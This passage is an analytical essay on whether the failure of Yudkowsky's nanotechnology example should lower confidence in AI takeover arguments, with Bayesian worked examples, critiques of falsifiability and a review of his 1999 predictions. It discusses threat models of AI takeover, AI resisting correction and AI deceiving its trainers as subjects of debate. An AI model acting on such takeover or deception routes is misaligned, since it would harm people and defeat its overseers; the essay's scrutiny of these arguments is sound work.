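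Another forum writer estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI by multiplying the chances that each of several protections would fail. For two of these protections, the writer gave a 20% chance that a superintelligence would be unable to kill or disempower everyone, and a 60% chance that a frightening near miss would lead people to shut the technology down. If removing nanotechnology raised the first figure to 40%, the estimate would fall to about 2%. If the extra time instead raised the second figure to 80%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%.

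## Whether debunking a famous example should lower confidence

Ruling out nanotechnology leaves an AI with one fewer route to takeover. Learning that the best-known example in a debate was wrong can have a larger effect, because it may also change what people should think of the other examples and of whoever picked them. If chemists proved that Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria could never work, they would rule out that route, but reasonable people could still disagree about what else the proof showed.

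### What the failure is evidence about

How much a failed nanotechnology example should lower confidence in other routes to AI takeover depends on why it failed. If it failed because tiny carbon-carrying tools stick to each other, that is no reason to doubt routes that use robots or engineered diseases. If it failed because the machines would need thirty years of laboratory work that no amount of thinking could shorten, an AI's plan for a new disease would look weaker too. titotal raised objections of both kinds in 2023.

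The failure might also reflect on the judgement of the person who chose the example. Advocates presumably use their best example, so if it fails a specialist's examination, their weaker ones probably would too. This matters most where readers have to trust the advocate. Readers can work out for themselves how fast a doubling population grows, but hardly any can check a claim about what a superintelligence could design, so they rely partly on how often the advocate has been right about other things.

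Yudkowsky says he chose nanotechnology because other people had already done the calculations. The example that is easiest to analyse may not be the likeliest route to takeover, and showing that it fails would not show that other routes fail. The lower-bound argument can use another workable plan as its minimum.

However, if people analysed nanotechnology more carefully than any other exotic route and still got it wrong, an invention with only a paragraph of analysis deserves more doubt.

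Yudkowsky's early writing suggests another reason he chose nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted to build a self-improving AI quickly enough to prevent this. Later he came to see AI as the danger and kept nanotechnology as the AI's weapon. So he probably did not find the example by comparing everything an AI might use. That is a flaw in how he chose it, but it also makes the example's failure weaker evidence against the alternatives, because nobody had picked it as the best of them.

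### How far confidence should fall

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, clarifies the disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30% chance that the wider argument for AI takeover is sound. They think the example has a 60% chance of failing if the argument is sound and a 90% chance if it is not. These last two figures are called likelihoods.

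Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds. The argument is sound in 300 of them, and the example fails in 180 of those. In the other 700 the argument is unsound, and the example fails in 630. The example therefore fails in 810 worlds altogether, and the argument is sound in 180 of these:

0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 22%.

This person's confidence falls from 30% to about 22%. The drop is modest because they already put the chance of failure at 81%. A success would have surprised them more and raised their confidence to 63%. The next table keeps the starting point at 30% and changes the likelihoods.

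| Chance that the example fails if the argument is sound | Chance that it fails if the argument is unsound | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 46% |
| 60% | 90% | 22% | 63% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |
| 30% | 90% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 80% |

After a failure, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so 60% and 90% give the same answer as 40% and 60%. The top row applies to someone who regards nanotechnology as purely an illustration, and the bottom row to someone who thinks a sound argument would almost certainly have come with a working example.

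The last column helps check whether a reader's views are consistent. Anyone who says that their confidence wouldn't change if the example failed has to accept that it wouldn't have changed if the example had succeeded either. An advocate therefore can't offer the example as support and then say that its failure makes no difference. When the example fails, a reader who knew of no other workable plan should lose some confidence, and one who already knew of several good plans would lose much less.

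Nobody has actually proved that the machines are impossible. titotal's investigation gave reasons to think failure more likely, which is weaker evidence. If it raised this person's chance of failure from 81% to 90%, their confidence would become

0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 63% ≈ 26%.

Chemists who always assumed the machines would fail have nothing to revise. People who have already lowered their estimate because an AI would have one fewer route should not lower it again for the same reason.

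### Could anything count against the argument?

A defender who replaces every failed example with a new one can keep the argument going forever. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world.

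In their essay, Barnett and colleagues write mainly about what AIs will want, and little about weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals very different from ours. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory "only ever explains data after the fact". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. They write that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison the staff, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

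Collier takes the danger from superintelligent AI seriously but reaches a similar verdict in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the same book for Asterisk. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because Yudkowsky and Soares cite facts about today's AI when they help and fall back on pure reasoning when they don't. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand, and concluded that such AIs would have alien values. In the book, he and Soares reach the same conclusion about neural networks, which nobody writes by hand.

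Yudkowsky has said that his arguments do not depend on nanotechnology. He also told Collier that they do not depend on AI improving very suddenly, though Collier disagrees. Each of his claims may be true, since an argument can have several independent supports. But if an advocate calls each premise optional when someone challenges it, readers can't tell which premises the conclusion needs.

Readers of the Mechanize essay offered two main replies. One commenter thought that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical instead of empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about future AIs that can think of it too. Another called the alien goals a red herring, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals would also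 be dangerous. That commenter wished the essay had strengthened the argument before trying to refute it.

The reply about logic is right that people can reason well about a machine before it exists. Engineers do this with every new bridge, but they start from tested facts about steel. The argument for takeover also has factual premises, such as that a very clever designer would need few experiments, and people can test some of these on weaker AIs. So calling the whole argument unfalsifiable seems too strong, though the charge is fair against a defender who answers each objection by appealing to an invention that nobody has thought of.

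Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders also make a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, they are too powerful to switch off easily but unable to take over the world. They expect people to use that stage to find and correct problems. As evidence, they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, over which the models became much better at following instructions as OpenAI fixed one fault after another. But the forecast is about systems that could sometimes resist correction, which those models could not do.

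### "No later than 2010"

Critics also use Yudkowsky's old predictions as evidence about his judgement. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says that many predicted catastrophes never happened and that Yudkowsky "once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity 'no later than 2010'".

The four words in the inner quotation marks are genuine, but the newspaper attached them to the wrong claim. They come from the 1999 passage that titotal quoted in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, where Yudkowsky estimated when nanotechnology would arrive: "My own guess would be no later than 2010." The passage gives no date for human extinction.

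He did expect nanotechnology to have terrible consequences. In *Re: Major Technologies*, an email from January 1999, he called it a "wild card" that might appear at any time or never. If it did appear, he expected its first uses to be "entirely destructive" and somebody to reduce the Earth to grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines. In an August email, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, he sketched a timetable in which military goo would arrive three months after the first nanotechnology, defences against accidental goo would arrive after a year, and defences against military goo would never arrive. He also wrote that year that a war fought with nanotechnology was realistic before 2015.

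*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, an ironic forum post, attributes an even more specific forecast to him second-hand, with a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and at least a 70% chance of extinction. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he estimated that if progress continued at its current rate, there was a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, a date he then moved to "2010, or earlier". He also discussed building survival stations in space, in case nanotechnology came before AI.

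Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would probably arrive by about 2010 and could easily kill everyone. He was wrong about the date, but the Guardian misreported his guess about the technology as a flat prediction of extinction by a set date. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) had already made a more accurate criticism. It lists "near-term extinction from nanotech" among several predictions that turned out to be wrong or overconfident, and argues that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky's figures.

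Yudkowsky was 19 or 20 when he made the guess. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and one defender compared the criticism to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now.

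However, Garfinkel conceded that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and that readers need to know this before deciding how much weight to give them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that those with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from giving reliable probabilities, and that people choosing a career or a policy need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

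The 1999 guess is stronger evidence about Yudkowsky's confidence than about AI. He was predicting what human researchers would build, and they did not build it. In the same appendix he gave 2020 as his date for AI, which has proved much more accurate. His record is a good reason to distrust his present forecast, which the Guardian describes as a chance of doom above 99%, but it doesn't show what the right number is. The Guardian also pointed out that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

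### What the example does to an audience

How an idea sounds is poor evidence about whether it is true, although it strongly affects who keeps listening. Émile Torres dismissed the idea of diamondoid bacteria as "patently ridiculous". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith listed the phrase with paperclips and whirling knives among the things that made AI risk feel unreal to him, but he thought that technology of this kind might still arrive.

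The 2013 post *For FAI* is mostly about this second problem. Its writer suspected that people added nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible. A takeover that uses nanotechnology can't be more likely than a takeover by any means, but vivid details often make a story feel more likely, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The detail had the opposite effect on the writer, who thought that someone who first heard about the step from clever computers to nanobots would dismiss the whole movement as soft science fiction. The post recommended using examples of takeover by "less magical means", such as rigging elections and manipulating people.

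One reader agreed that nanotechnology was unnecessary and likely to put people off. Another accepted that an AI could use conventional methods but didn't expect it to, saying that it could also paint the Moon yellow.

Readers of "AGI Ruin" had much the same discussion nine years later. One commenter, who was not convinced that nanotechnology would work, advised using clearly plausible routes to show that a takeover is possible. The commenter would still say that a much smarter opponent would probably do something stranger. The reply was that people who expect nanotechnology to matter should at least mention it, be open about how odd it sounds, and patiently explain their reasoning. In a separate thread, a reader reported seeing several posts by sceptics who gave Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a main reason for rejecting the whole argument.

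These pieces of advice are compatible. It would be better for a writer who expects nanotechnology to start with hacking and robots, then say that they expect nanotechnology. Mentioning only hacking and robots would mislead readers about what the writer believes, while opening with nanotechnology would make them judge the chemistry before they have heard the argument.

But a plainer example has not satisfied critics. Sable defeats humanity before it has nanotechnology, yet Barnett and colleagues complained that a third of the book was a story about a fictional AI. The Spectator called the argument urgent but "not well developed", and linked the book to Yudkowsky's past as a writer of fan fiction. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by a reader who had looked forward to the book, calls its argument "completely abstract". If some readers find the book too fictional and others too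 abstract, nanotechnology may not be the main problem, and both groups may lack something they can check.

### A fair test of many routes

People can test the argument that AI could take over by many routes if its defenders list those routes in advance. Suppose they list ten. A believer thinks each route has a 50% chance of surviving expert examination, a sceptic thinks each has a 10% chance, and an observer considers the two equally likely to be right. Experts then examine three of the routes, chosen at random, and all three fail.

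That result had a 12.5% chance (0.5³) on the believer's figure and about a 73% chance (0.9³) on the sceptic's. The observer should now think the believer is only about 15% likely to be right, compared with 36% after a single failure.

If the routes succeed or fail independently, three failures would lower the observer's estimate of the chance that at least one works from 83% for all ten to 59% for the remaining seven. Even the sceptic's 10% per route gives about a 52% chance that at least one of the seven works. Three failures would therefore seriously weaken the argument without refuting it, and one famous failure would weaken it less.

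The route has to be chosen at random, because otherwise a critic could pick the weakest one on the list and an advocate the strongest. The defenders also have to finish the list before the examination starts, or they could add a new route whenever an old one failed. They cannot include "something nobody has thought of", because no expert could examine it. Evidence about unknown inventions has to be indirect, such as how far a chess player's skill can make up for missing pieces.

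Both sides should also say which outcome they are testing, because a route that could not kill everyone might still allow a takeover.

Testing the steps that many routes share would be more efficient. Believers and sceptics could each predict how many rounds of experiments the next generation of AI will need to produce a new kind of working molecular machine. If the number stopped falling as AIs improved, every plan that depends on a secret laboratory would look less likely to succeed. If it fell to one or two, people who had relied on experiments being slow would have to reconsider. These forecasts would also be the kind of prediction about earlier systems that Barnett and colleagues asked for.
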